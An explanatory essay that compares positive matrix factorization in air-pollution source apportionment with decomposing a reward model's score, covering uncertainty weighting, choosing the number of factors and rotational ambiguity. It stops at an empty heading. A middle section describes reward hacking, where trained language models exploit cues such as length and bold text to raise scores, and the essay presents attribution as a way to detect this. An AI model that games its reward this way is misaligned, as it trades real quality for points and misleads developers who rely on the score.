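# Attributing a learned reward to its sources: what air-pollution source apportionment shows about reading a reward model

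## Two mixed signals: polluted air and a reward score

Source apportionment means estimating how much each pollution source contributed to what an instrument measured at one place. A monitoring station draws air through a filter for a day, and a laboratory analyses the trapped particles and lists the concentrations of silicon, lead, sulphate and so on. The list doesn't show where each substance came from, and traffic, windblown soil and a coal-fired power station may all have added to the same concentration. Scientists have tried to work out the sources from such lists since the 1960s, and the work is now fairly routine. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers software for it, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has a 2019 guide with a harmonised European protocol on its *Source Apportionment* website.

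A reward model poses a similar problem. It is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, which developers use as a score when they train a language model. That score is also a mixture. An answer may score well because it is correct, polite, or long, and the score alone does not show which.

### Working back from a filter to its sources

Slides from FAIRMODE (2021), a European forum for air-quality modelling, distinguish source models from receptor models. A source model works forward from emission rates and atmospheric dispersion to calculate the concentration at some place. A receptor model works backward from the concentrations at a station (the "receptor") to calculate how much material from each source arrived there. This requires some knowledge, perhaps only qualitative, of what each kind of source emits. A receptor model does not separate the effects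 of emission and dispersion, so a strong source far away and a weak one nearby can look alike.

What makes the backward calculation possible is conservation of mass. As the chemist Hopke (2021), in *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*, sets it out, the amount of each chemical in a sample is the sum of what the separate sources put there. In symbols:

x_ij = Σ_k g_ik f_kj + e_ij

Take a roadside filter from the years of leaded petrol, with two sources, traffic and soil, and invented round numbers.

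- x_ij is the measured concentration of species j (a chemical element or compound) in sample i. Here the species are lead and silicon.
- g_ik is the contribution: how much material from source k is in sample i. Say each cubic metre of air held 10 micrograms of traffic particles and 5 of soil.
- f_kj is the profile: the fraction of source k's material that consists of species j. Say traffic particles are one tenth lead and one hundredth silicon, while soil is a quarter silicon and has no lead worth counting.
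- e_ij is the residual, whatever the sources in the sum leave unexplained.

The sum for lead is 10 × 0.10 + 5 × 0 = 1.00 microgram. For silicon it is 10 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.35. If the laboratory reports 1.40 for silicon, the residual is 0.05, which could come from measurement error or a third source that nobody thought of.

The analyst starts with only the left-hand side. If the source profiles are known, the rest is easy. All the lead comes from traffic, which puts traffic at 10 micrograms, and the 1.30 of silicon left after subtracting traffic's share implies 5.2 micrograms of soil. The stray 0.05 ends up in the soil estimate because two sources can fit two species exactly, leaving no residual. Real analyses use more species than sources. Hopke notes that for many places the sources are unknown, or nobody has measured what the local ones emit. The analyst then has to infer the profiles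 and the contributions together.

Doing so relies on how the species vary from sample to sample. Hopke's example is a site near a specialty steel mill and a highway, again with cars burning leaded petrol. Laboratory staff measure lead, bromine and chromium in many samples and plot each sample as a point in three dimensions. Lead and bromine rise and fall together because the cars emit them in a fixed proportion, while chromium varies independently. The three species therefore show only two independent patterns, which implies two sources.

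Real data sets are much larger. Brown, Eberly and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for estimating uncertainty in PMF solutions*, used 642 daily samples from Sacramento, California, with 19 species measured in each, for a total of 12,198 measurements. A solution with five sources has 3,305 unknowns, consisting of five contributions for each sample and 19 profile values for each source. Having more measurements than unknowns does not by itself guarantee a single answer.

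Hopke lists four physical constraints that narrow the possible solutions: the model must reproduce the data, no source can contain a negative percentage of an element, no source can emit negative mass, and the sources together cannot account for more of an element than the filter held. Positive matrix factorization (PMF), the standard method, imposes the two non-negativity constraints while it fits the data, and gives less weight to less certain measurements. PMF produces "factors", mathematical components without names. The user has to interpret their profiles to identify the source types, as EPA (2014) tells users of its software. For example, a factor rich in silicon and calcium is probably soil.

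### How a reward model learns to score

Training a reward model begins with comparisons. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologizing politely, with a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A human labeler marks the polite answer as better, and the question with its two ranked answers becomes one of the many thousands of preference pairs in a data set.

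The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of choice. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeler perceives each answer's reward plus some random noise and picks the answer with the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the noise terms are independent draws from a single Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. The formula is an idealisation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading it as a claim that human values are a single number.

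During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected). It is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

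The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero and a score of 5 means nothing on its own. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given question leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zeng and colleagues point out that the reward becomes unique only once someone fixes the value of a reference answer.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such data well will also learn to reward confidence.

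Inside the network, the score comes from a very simple last step. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put a "reward head" in its place. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, writes it as

r = w·h + b.

Here h is the list of internal activations at the last token (the last word fragment) of the answer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the two reward models that Nadaf studied, each list has 4,096 entries. The score is therefore a sum of 4,096 products plus a constant, and anyone with the model's weights can inspect every term. But the terms have no labels, and the 32 layers that produce h do not simply add up contributions from parts of the text.

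Developers then use the score to train a language model, called the "policy". The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with strength β keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal solution to this trade-off, which Zeng and colleagues give in closed form, each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, one extra point multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 7, and two extra points by about 55. Developers only approximate this solution in practice, but the formula shows that whatever earns points, for good reasons or bad ones, becomes much more common.

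### Learned rewards beside automatic checks and AI graders

Learned scores are one of several kinds of reward in current use. When a program can check the answer, most developers use that instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, advises making tasks verifiable wherever possible, because a program that runs the tests or compares the final number takes little compute, gives the same score every time and has fewer flaws to exploit. The book reserves learned reward models for tasks that are hard to check this way, chiefly open-ended helpfulness.

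AI graders are an alternative for those same tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how rubrics break answer quality into explicit criteria, which a language model judges one by one before a formula combines the verdicts into a score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a rubric-based judge nine times the weight of a rule-based check, which serves as an objective anchor.

Technical reports on large models from 2026 differ in how much they still rely on the older kind of reward model. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based rewards, AI graders that generate their evaluations, and "outcome reward models", which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) defines as models that assign a single number to a complete solution. *GLM-5* reports that the outcome models give a steadier signal than the AI graders and make training efficient, but are easier to exploit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)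 drops scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, the language model itself acts as the grader, guided by rubrics.

Nadaf calls the reward model the most safety-critical component of the alignment pipeline. That is out of date for a pipeline like DeepSeek's, at least if "reward model" means a network with a scalar head, but it remains a fair concern for a mixed system like GLM-5's. Scores from a scalar head are also the easiest to decompose, because the head computes them as an explicit sum.

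### Reward hacking, and why people want to see inside the score

Reward hacking occurs when training drives a model to exploit flaws in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to represent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) traces much of it to spurious correlations, where the reward model learned to score surface cues in themselves because they accompanied good answers in the preference data.

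Length is the standard example. People tend to rate longer answers higher, perhaps because longer answers often do contain more. A reward model trained on their choices learns this pattern, and the policy then gains points by writing more, whether or not the extra text helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which answers grew steadily longer over rounds of training, and suggests that length is easier to capture in a single number than a subtler quality such as conciseness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the other features that can raise a score. Length can be a problem with AI graders too, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) adds a length penalty to its own to stop answers from growing during training.

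Results in *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggest that correcting for length is easy to get wrong. The paper found significant length-related biases in every reward model it tested, but not all in the same direction. One older model did no better than chance at scoring correct answers above incorrect ones when both had their ordinary lengths, but it usually scored the correct ones higher when they were verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, instead scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

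This is a major reason people want to know what a reward model rewards. A developer can read a rule-based reward and work out what training will push the model towards, but a learned reward has no rule to read. Testers can probe for biases they already suspect, and Nadaf describes this kind of behavioural testing as mature, but a test for length bias finds little else. An attribution, which states how much of a score is due to each feature, might reveal something nobody had thought to test for. A developer could also use it to check that a correction had removed a bias rather than reversed it.

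### The proposed correspondence

Both problems run backward from a total to its parts. Zeng and colleagues themselves compare learning a preference model to the inverse problems of signal processing, where engineers reconstruct a signal from what they observed. Duan and colleagues have already built a reward model out of non-negative factors, which are close relatives of the ones in PMF. Laid side by side, the pieces match up like this:

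| Source apportionment | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Sample: one day's filter | Answer: one response to one question |
| Species: lead, silicon | Measured property: number of characters, number of bold passages, an internal activation |
| Source: traffic, soil | Rewarded feature: correctness, politeness, padding |
| Mass: micrograms per cubic metre of air | Score: the reward model's output |

In this analogy, a table of answers and their measured properties replaces the table of filters and chemical species. Padding might raise the character count and the number of paragraph breaks together, much as cars once raised lead and bromine together. A factorization might then identify padding as one factor and estimate its share of the score.

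Source apportionment works on air because masses add up and are never negative. Neither property is guaranteed for a reward score. The question is whether the two cases are still similar enough for apportionment methods, including those for estimating error, to show reliably what a reward model rewards.

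## How positive matrix factorization splits a mixture

PMF starts from a table of concentrations, with a row for each sample and a column for each species, and a second table that gives the uncertainty of each concentration. The analyst chooses the number of factors, and the software fits the contributions (G) and profiles (F). *EPA Positive Matrix Factorization (PMF) 5.0 Fundamentals and User Guide* (Norris, Duvall and colleagues, 2014) gives 10 to 20 species and 100 samples as a common size for data on fine particles.

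Analysts may have to remove some samples before fitting, because PMF does not model rare, brief and intense sources well. In the guide's Baltimore example, they removed nine samples, all from around the Fourth of July or New Year, when fireworks affect the air.

### Giving each value an uncertainty

Laboratories often report an uncertainty with each measurement. Where they don't, EPA's software can calculate one from two numbers for each species: a percentage error and a detection limit, below which the instrument cannot reliably tell the substance from nothing. The formulas in Norris and colleagues are

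u = √[(error fraction × concentration)² + (0.5 × detection limit)²] above the detection limit, and

u = 5/6 × detection limit at or below it.

Suppose zinc has a detection limit of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre and an error fraction of 10%. A reading of 0.30 then has an uncertainty of about 0.032, and a reading of 0.01 has one of about 0.017. The low reading's uncertainty is smaller in absolute terms but much larger relative to the reading. PMF divides each misfit by the reading's uncertainty and squares the result, so a model that predicted no zinc would receive a penalty of 90 for the high reading and only 0.36 for the low one. Almost any prediction near zero therefore adds little penalty for the low reading, which is below the detection limit and so can't be measured precisely.

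Analysts sometimes replace readings below the detection limit with a fixed value. Paatero, Eberly and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for estimating uncertainty in factor analytic solutions*, warn that this "censoring" can introduce error, because the altered table is no longer a sum of sources plus noise. For Sacramento, Brown and colleagues used the readings as reported, including low and negative values. A missing value, unlike a reading below the detection limit, is not known to be small. EPA's software can drop the whole sample or fill the gap with the species' median and assign an uncertainty of four times that median.

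Analysts also judge each species as a whole. To calculate a species' signal-to-noise ratio, the software subtracts the uncertainty from each concentration, divides the result by the uncertainty, and averages over the samples, counting concentrations below their uncertainty as zero. A species whose concentrations are always twice their uncertainty has a ratio of 1. If the analyst knows little else about the data, the guide suggests marking species below 0.5 as "bad", which excludes them, and those between 0.5 and 1 as "weak", which triples their uncertainties. This rule of thumb would exclude seven species from the Baltimore data, including aluminium and arsenic, but the guide's worked example keeps all seven as weak.

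In one experiment, errors in the uncertainties had a fairly mild effect on average but a large effect on some sources. Norris and colleagues summarize the experiment, in which Christensen and Schauer (2008) multiplied every uncertainty by a random number averaging 1 and refitted the model. The average relative error was 8% when the multipliers had a standard deviation of 0.25, and 17% when it was 0.75. At the largest setting, the error in the day-to-day contributions exceeded 30% for four of the ten sources, and the fitted profile for petrol exhaust had a correlation of only 59% with the true one.

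### Minimizing Q

The quantity that PMF minimizes is

Q = Σ_i Σ_j [(x_ij − Σ_k g_ik f_kj) / u_ij]².

The inner sum is the model's prediction for species j in sample i. On the roadside filter described earlier, the sources accounted for 1.35 micrograms of silicon and the laboratory reported 1.40. With an uncertainty of 0.05, that misfit adds 1 to Q. If the analyst marks silicon as weak, the uncertainty triples to 0.15, which cuts the value's weight to a ninth, so the same misfit adds only 0.11.

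PMF differs from principal component analysis, the most common form of factor analysis, because it divides by individual uncertainties. Principal component analysis in effect rescales whole rows or columns of the table. Hopke explains that this rescaling distorts the result when precision varies from one value to the next, and that the standard algebra behind principal components cannot reproduce a table in which every value has its own scale. Principal components can also contain negative amounts, and Paatero and Tapper (1994) found in *Positive matrix factorization* that analysts often could not remove all of these by transforming the components afterwards.

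Squaring gives extreme values a lot of influence, so PMF has a "robust" mode that limits it. In Hopke's version, residuals up to four times the uncertainty are squared as usual. Beyond that, the penalty grows in proportion to the residual, so a residual of ten uncertainties adds 40 to Q instead of 100. Hopke generally advises using this mode for environmental data, but unusual samples can be informative. Paatero and colleagues give the example of days when heavy snow stops the traffic. The readings may look like outliers, but they show what the air contains without traffic, so an analyst who downweights them loses some of the best evidence about the traffic factor.

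The rule against negative contributions has a small allowance. EPA's software scales each factor's contributions to average 1, and the settings that Brown and colleagues list let a single contribution fall as low as −0.2. If soil contributes 5 micrograms on an average day, its estimated contribution on a particular day can be as low as −1. Negative contributions have no physical meaning, but they are probably allowed because of measurement noise. On a day with no soil dust, measurement errors push the best estimate slightly above or below zero. A hard floor at zero would remove the low errors and keep the high ones, so the average for such days would be too high. The exact limit is a matter of choice. Paatero and colleagues used −0.10 in their simulations, and the original program, PMF2, reported no negative values.

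Paatero and Tapper first searched for the lowest Q using alternating least squares. This method starts with arbitrary profiles and holds them fixed, so the contributions can be calculated by ordinary weighted regression. It then holds those contributions fixed, recalculates the profiles, and repeats both steps until Q stops falling. This can be slow. The current program, ME-2, uses the slope of Q to reduce it in steps, and stops when Q has changed by less than 0.0003 over 100 consecutive steps.

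A downhill search can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point, so analysts usually repeat it from different random starting profiles. Norris and colleagues recommend 20 runs while developing a solution and 100 for the final one. By default, the software selects the run with the lowest robust Q. If Q varies a lot between runs, the data do not lead reliably to one minimum. Even runs with similar Q can have different profiles.

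### What Q should come to

If the model is right and the uncertainties are right, a typical prediction misses by about one uncertainty and adds about 1 to Q. Eberly (2005), in *EPA PMF 1.1 User's Guide*, therefore suggests as a basic guide that Q should roughly equal the number of data values. The fit, however, also adjusts its own numbers to match some of the noise, which makes Q smaller. The later formula subtracts them:

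expected Q = (number of data values, leaving out weak species) − (number of elements in G and F).

A hypothetical table of 10 samples and 6 species, none of them weak, has 60 values. A two-factor solution has 20 contributions and 12 profile values, so the expected Q is 60 − 32 = 28.

| Factors | Contributions | Profile values | Expected Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 44 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 28 |
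| 3 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | −4 |

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the negative value in the last row means the table is too small to support four factors. Real tables are larger. For the Sacramento data, the expected Q is 8,893 with five factors, 8,232 with six and 7,571 with seven.

The formula can be checked against simulations by Paatero and colleagues. They built artificial samples from four sources (copper smelting, coal burning, sea salt and soil) with 16 species, added random errors of known size, and fitted four factors. For 50 samples, the formula gives a Q of 536, and their fits had a robust Q between 500 and 600. For 261 samples, it gives 3,068, and they report about 3,000.

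That agreement depended on correct uncertainties. In another case the researchers deliberately supplied wrong ones, using a formula that overstated the error of any concentration below about 0.05 micrograms, and fitted five factors to data from the same four sources. Robust Q was 340 for the small data set and about 1,800 for the large one, against expected values of 470 and 2,791. Judged by Q alone, the faulty model fitted better than a correct one should, so a low Q may only mean that the analyst overstated the uncertainties.

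### Residuals and the number of factors

Q is one number for the whole table, so analysts also look at where the misfit lies. The guide by Norris and colleagues recommends dividing each species' residuals by their uncertainties and plotting the results. In a good fit, these scaled residuals form a symmetrical hump between −3 and +3. Large positive residuals mean that the air held more of the species than the factors account for, perhaps because it came from a source active on only a few days. The software also calculates the share of Q from each species and each sample, and divides it by its expected value. In one example from the guide, elemental and organic carbon had high ratios, which suggested that another factor might explain the motor-vehicle particles better. Two days also stood out, and the guide recommends investigating whether they had an unusual source.

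The number of factors is harder to settle, because PMF does not estimate it. An extra factor can always lower the best Q, even if it fits only noise. In the Sacramento data, each extra factor adds 661 adjustable numbers and lowers the expected Q by 661. Hopke advises looking for the point after which more factors no longer improve Q significantly, and adds that with too many or too few factors, runs from different starting points more often reach different solutions. Paatero and colleagues could not find a general threshold for a significant change in Q. If the model described the air perfectly, a difference of about 20 units might be enough to reject a solution. But real sources change over time and particles react on their way to the station, so a significant difference might be 0.5% of Q in one data set and 5% in another.

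Their five-factor fits show what an unnecessary factor can look like. With 50 samples, the extra factor combined some carbon, nickel, sulphur and particle mass from several real sources. With 261 samples, the coal factor split in two. The split is more worrying because an analyst could easily give each half a plausible name, such as two different power stations. Error diagnostics that refit the model to altered data flagged the problem in both cases. The final choice of how many factors to use also depends on judgment. EPA's *Positive Matrix Factorization Model Frequently Asked Questions* tells users to check that Q is stable over at least 20 runs, examine the residuals, and then judge whether the profiles can be interpreted.

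### When the analyst already knows the profiles

Chemical mass balance (CMB) works like the earlier hand calculation with lead and silicon. The analyst supplies measured profiles, and the program fits only the contributions. CMB needs only one sample, whereas PMF needs many samples in which the sources vary in different ways. Paatero and colleagues recommend making the samples as different as possible, for instance by measuring in different weather.

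CMB depends on the list of sources being complete and the profiles being right for the place and time. Suppose refiners have halved the lead in petrol since the traffic profile in the earlier example was measured. Ten micrograms of traffic particles now contain 0.5 micrograms of lead instead of 1.0. With the old profile, CMB estimates 5 micrograms of traffic particles, half the true amount, and raises the soil estimate slightly, from 5 to 5.2. The calculation fits both species exactly, so the residuals don't reveal the error. Only a separate measurement of the total particle mass would show that nearly 5 micrograms were unaccounted for.

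PMF could learn the new lead content from the data, but it may merge two sources that always rise and fall together into one factor, or split a source whose composition changes. Even with perfect data, non-negativity alone does not usually determine G and F uniquely.

CMB and PMF share some weaknesses. Norris and colleagues describe a test by Miller and colleagues (2002), who simulated people's exposure to vapours from six kinds of source, including tobacco smoke, paint and car exhaust, and applied CMB, PMF and two other methods. All four found only the major sources, missing those that contributed 5% of the total, and none could separate sources with similar chemical profiles. PMF's profiles came closest to those of the simulated major sources.

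CMB and PMF often agree on the main sources in real air samples. Rizzo and Scheff (2007), also cited in the guide, found that the two methods' estimates of the main contributions correlated well and were similar in size. Jaeckels and colleagues (2007) also found good agreement on most factors, but PMF produced one that matched nothing in the CMB results. That factor could be a real source missing from the CMB list or a product of the fitting, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. Norris and colleagues recommend using the methods together where possible. Analysts can also combine them by fixing or limiting the parts of a profile they know and letting PMF fit the rest.

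### From PMF2 to ESAT

Pentti Paatero, a physicist at the University of Helsinki, developed PMF with Unto Tapper in the early 1990s. Their 1994 paper set out the model, with an uncertainty for each measurement and non-negative factors. In 1997 Paatero described PMF2, a program that adjusted contributions and profiles together instead of alternating between them. PMF2 could solve only one kind of problem, so in 1999 he published the Multilinear Engine, which reads a table defining the model and can handle extra constraints or data with a third dimension. EPA began building a graphical program around the engine's second version, ME-2, in 2003 and completed version 5.0 of that program in 2014.

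Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), used in machine learning, is closely related to positive matrix factorization. Lee and Seung's *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999) applied it to pictures of faces and to encyclopedia text. They required non-negativity because they wanted factors that resemble the parts of an object, which add up to a whole without cancelling each other, and not for a physical reason. Their *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000) analysed two simple procedures that multiply each element by a correction factor at every step, so that positive numbers stay positive, and proved that the misfit never increases.

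One of those procedures minimizes the ordinary sum of squares, which gives every entry in the table the same weight. This makes sense for the pixels of an image, which share one scale. In a table of air samples, where sulphate may be a thousand times as abundant as selenium, an unweighted fit would reproduce the sulphate, and selenium would have little effect on it, even if selenium was the better clue to a source. Anyone who uses the method in another field has to decide whether the entries should have equal weight and, if not, where to get the uncertainties used to weight them.

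EPA still offers version 5.0 of its program for download (*Positive Matrix Factorization Model for Environmental Data Analyses*), but it plans no updates and provides no technical support. The program was built for Windows 7 to 10 and can stall on large data sets. Its intended replacement is the Environmental Source Apportionment Toolkit (ESAT), an open-source Python package that Smith, Cyterski and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ESAT*. ESAT uses the older program's methods for estimating error but finds the factors with NMF algorithms, one of which accepts negative values in both the data and the contributions. It can also generate artificial data with known sources, so users can test how well it recovers them.

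The replacement is not finished. Hopke, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha Release of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Environmental Source Apportionment Toolkit*, planned a full release for late 2025 and a desktop version after that. In November 2026 Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, still listed version 2025.0.1, from June 2025, as the latest release and showed no code changes in the past year. Development appears to have stalled, and the older program that analysts still have is unsupported.

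## Why different answers fit equally well

A PMF solution can be wrong even with perfect data and the right number of factors. Usually many pairs of G and F fit the data exactly as well as the true pair, and the amount attributed to the same source can differ greatly between them. Analysts call this rotational ambiguity.

It follows from one line of matrix algebra. Take any square matrix T that has a row and a column for each factor and has an inverse, T⁻¹. Then

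GF = G(TT⁻¹)F = (GT)(T⁻¹F).

GT is a new table of contributions, and T⁻¹F is a new set of profiles. Together they predict the same concentration for every species in every sample, so the residuals and Q do not change. Replacing G and F in this way is traditionally called a "rotation", although Paatero, Hopke and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models*, point out that "linear transformation" would be more correct. PMF allows a rotation only if it leaves no negative numbers in either matrix.

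Some rotations make no practical difference. A diagonal T with positive entries only changes the factors' units. For example, it might double all of a factor's contributions and halve its profile, which leaves the amount of each species attributed to that factor unchanged. Other matrices only renumber the factors. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call a factorization unique if every other exact factorization differs from it only by rescaling and reordering. Rotations that mix factors matter because they reassign material from one source to another. The same algebra applies to any table written as a product of two matrices, including a table of answers and their measured properties.

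### Three samples and two sources

Suppose two sources emit only two species, A and B. A unit of source 1 contains 3 micrograms of A and 1 of B, and a unit of source 2 contains 1 of A and 3 of B, so the profiles are (3, 1) and (1, 3). An analyst collects three samples. The first contains one unit of each source, the second two units of source 1 and one of source 2, and the third one unit of source 1 and two of source 2. With no measurement error, the concentrations are (4, 4), (7, 5) and (5, 7). Source 1 supplied 8 of the 12 micrograms in the second sample, or 67%.

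The analyst sees only the concentrations, and all of these solutions reproduce them exactly:

| Profiles | Contributions to the three samples | Source 1's share of sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3), the truth | (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) | 67% |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (4, 4), (7, 5), (5, 7) | 58% |
| (7, 5) and (5, 7) | (1/3, 1/3), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 100% |
| (1, 0) and (5, 7) | (8/7, 4/7), (24/7, 5/7), (0, 1) | 29% |

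In the second row, each species is its own source. The matrix T that turns the true answer into this one is F itself, since multiplying F by its inverse gives the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the third row, the profiles are the second and third samples.

The full set of solutions is easy to work out for a table this small. Species A makes up 50%, 58% and 42% of the three samples. The composition of a mixture always lies between those of its ingredients, so one profile must be at least 58% A and the other at most 42%. Any such pair fits. If p is the fraction of A in the first profile and q the fraction in the second, source 1's share of the second sample is

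(7/12 − q) / (p − q).

The share ranges from 29%, when p is 1 and q is 5/12, to 100%, when p is 7/12. The true share is 67%, but every value in this range fits the data equally well.

Non-negativity does rule out some solutions. If T has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the new profiles are (2, 2), an average composition, and (1, −1), a contrast between the species. These somewhat resemble principal components and also reproduce the data, but the second profile contains a negative amount of B, and the third sample contains a negative amount of the second factor.

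Adding a thousand more filters with between 42% and 58% of species A would leave the range unchanged. To narrow it, the analyst needs more extreme samples or some other information.

In 1987, Henry called the factor analysis models then in use "ill-posed", meaning that the problem has solutions but not a unique one. Paatero and colleagues illustrate this with simulated mixtures of soil and basalt. On a plot of iron against silicon, each profile is a line from the origin, and a pair of profiles fits if the points lie between its two lines. Every sample contains both soil and basalt, so the true lines are somewhere between the axes and the pair that encloses the points most tightly, but the plot cannot show where.

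### How zeros remove the ambiguity

Paatero and colleagues explain what limits a rotation by breaking it into elementary steps, each involving two factors. A step subtracts r times the first factor's profile from the second's and compensates by adding r times the second factor's contributions to the first's. Starting from the true solution in the example, the analyst could subtract r times (3, 1) from (1, 3). The largest possible r is 1/3, where source 2's profile becomes (0, 8/3) and any further subtraction would make its amount of species A negative. This rotation attributes to source 1 all the A that source 2 emitted, along with some of the B, and raises source 1's share of the second sample from 67% to 78%. The value of r can also be negative, down to −1/2, where source 1's contribution to the third sample reaches zero and its share of the second sample is 50%.

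Two factors allow two such elementary rotations, because either profile can be subtracted from the other. Five factors, as in the Sacramento solution, allow 20.

A zero in F or G can rule out a rotation that would make that entry negative. If source 1 emits a species that source 2 does not, subtracting any of source 1's profile from source 2's (a positive r) would make source 2's amount of that species (an entry in F) negative. If a sample contains source 2 but no source 1, a negative r would make source 1's contribution to that sample (an entry in G) negative.

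Both kinds can be added to the example. The analyst could collect two more samples, (3, 1) and (1, 3), on days when only one source was active. Alternatively, each source could also emit, per unit, one microgram of a marker species that the other does not emit, making the profiles (3, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 1). The true share is still 67%.

| Available data | Possible shares for source 1 in sample 2 |
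|---|---|
| Three mixed samples | 29% to 100% |
| With a sample of each source alone | 44% to 78% |
| With a marker species for each source | 50% to 100% |
| With both | 67% |

Two of the filters now contain exactly the true profiles, but these samples of single sources are not enough to determine the answer because the analyst does not know that they are pure. The sample (3, 1) could equally be a mixture of a source that emits only A and another source.

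Gillis and Rajkó show that, for two sources, the solution is unique if and only if each source has a marker species and a sample from which the other source is absent. If both sources have such samples but only source 1 has a marker, the analyst can recover source 2's profile but not source 1's. The marker rules out subtracting any of source 1's profile from source 2's, but the reverse subtraction is still possible. Gillis and Rajkó study such partial results because some sources in a real mixture may be recoverable when others are not.

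With three or more factors, checking the elementary rotations one at a time is not enough to show that a solution is unique. Gillis and Rajkó give an example with three samples, (2, 1, 1, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3, 2). One solution treats each sample as a source, and no small rotation can change its first profile, (2, 1, 1, 0). Small adjustments to this solution would never reveal a quite different one that also fits exactly, with the profiles (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2). In this second solution, the first sample is a mixture of the first two sources.

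### Conditions for a unique answer

Gillis and Rajkó state a mathematical condition that any unique solution must meet. For every pair of sources, each must emit some species that the other lacks, and each must appear in some sample where the other is absent. Otherwise an analyst could subtract a little of one source from the other and still fit the data equally well. With three or more sources, a solution can meet this condition and still not be unique.

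*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) treats the question geometrically. Each sample is a point in a space with one dimension per species. The profiles are the edges of a cone that must contain all the points and stay within the region where no coordinate is negative. The solution is unique when only one such cone exists. If there are as many sources as species and every measurement is above zero, the cone can always be narrowed slightly, so the solution is never unique.

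Their positive result concerns pictures made of parts. It requires "separability", which means that every part in every position has some pixel that no other part or position uses. In air data, that pixel corresponds to a marker species. The result also requires the pictures to show all combinations of positions, which ensures that each part is absent from enough different pictures. An air data set would similarly need enough samples without each source, with the other sources present in varying proportions.

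Donoho and Stodden tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions. It did not recover the torso, which appeared in every drawing and so violated the conditions, as a separate part, and traces of the torso appeared in several of the recovered limbs. A regional haze present in every air sample would probably cause the same problem, since no filter would show what the air contained without it.

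Air data are unlikely to satisfy separability in both matrices. In *Geometric Identification and Consistent Estimation of Source Apportionment*, Jin, Spada and colleagues (2025) observe that sources rarely emit exactly none of a pollutant and that a day with only one active source is unlikely. Mathematicians have since found a weaker requirement, the "sufficiently scattered condition". Gillis and Rajkó cite a proof that the solution is unique if both G and F satisfy it.

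With three sources, each sample can be plotted by its mixture on a triangle whose corners represent the pure sources. Separability requires a sample at every corner. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), the weaker condition requires the area spanned by the samples to contain the circle that just touches all three sides, and adds a technical rule about where the circle may meet the area's boundary. Six samples can meet this condition without any source appearing alone, for example if each contains 75% of one source and 25% of another, in all six combinations.

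Every sample in that case contains two of the three sources. If every species also comes from two of the three, each sample must contain at least one source of each species, so the table of measurements has no zeros. The table can still have a unique solution, because there are more species than sources. Uniqueness depends on the zeros in G and F, which the analyst cannot see. Even when both matrices are known, checking the condition is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to exist for large problems.

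Another approach adds a rule for choosing among the solutions. Minimum-volume factorization picks the profiles that enclose the samples most tightly. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) instead maximizes a measure of how widely the contributions are spread, which is equivalent when the fit is exact. With noiseless data, both methods have a unique answer if the contributions alone are sufficiently scattered, so the profiles need no zeros. On the three mixed samples in the example, however, the tightest profiles are (7, 5) and (5, 7), which attribute 100% of the second sample to source 1. The rule gives the right answer once the analyst adds samples of each source alone. It always produces an answer, but the answer's correctness depends on a condition that the data can't confirm.

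### Mapping the whole set of solutions

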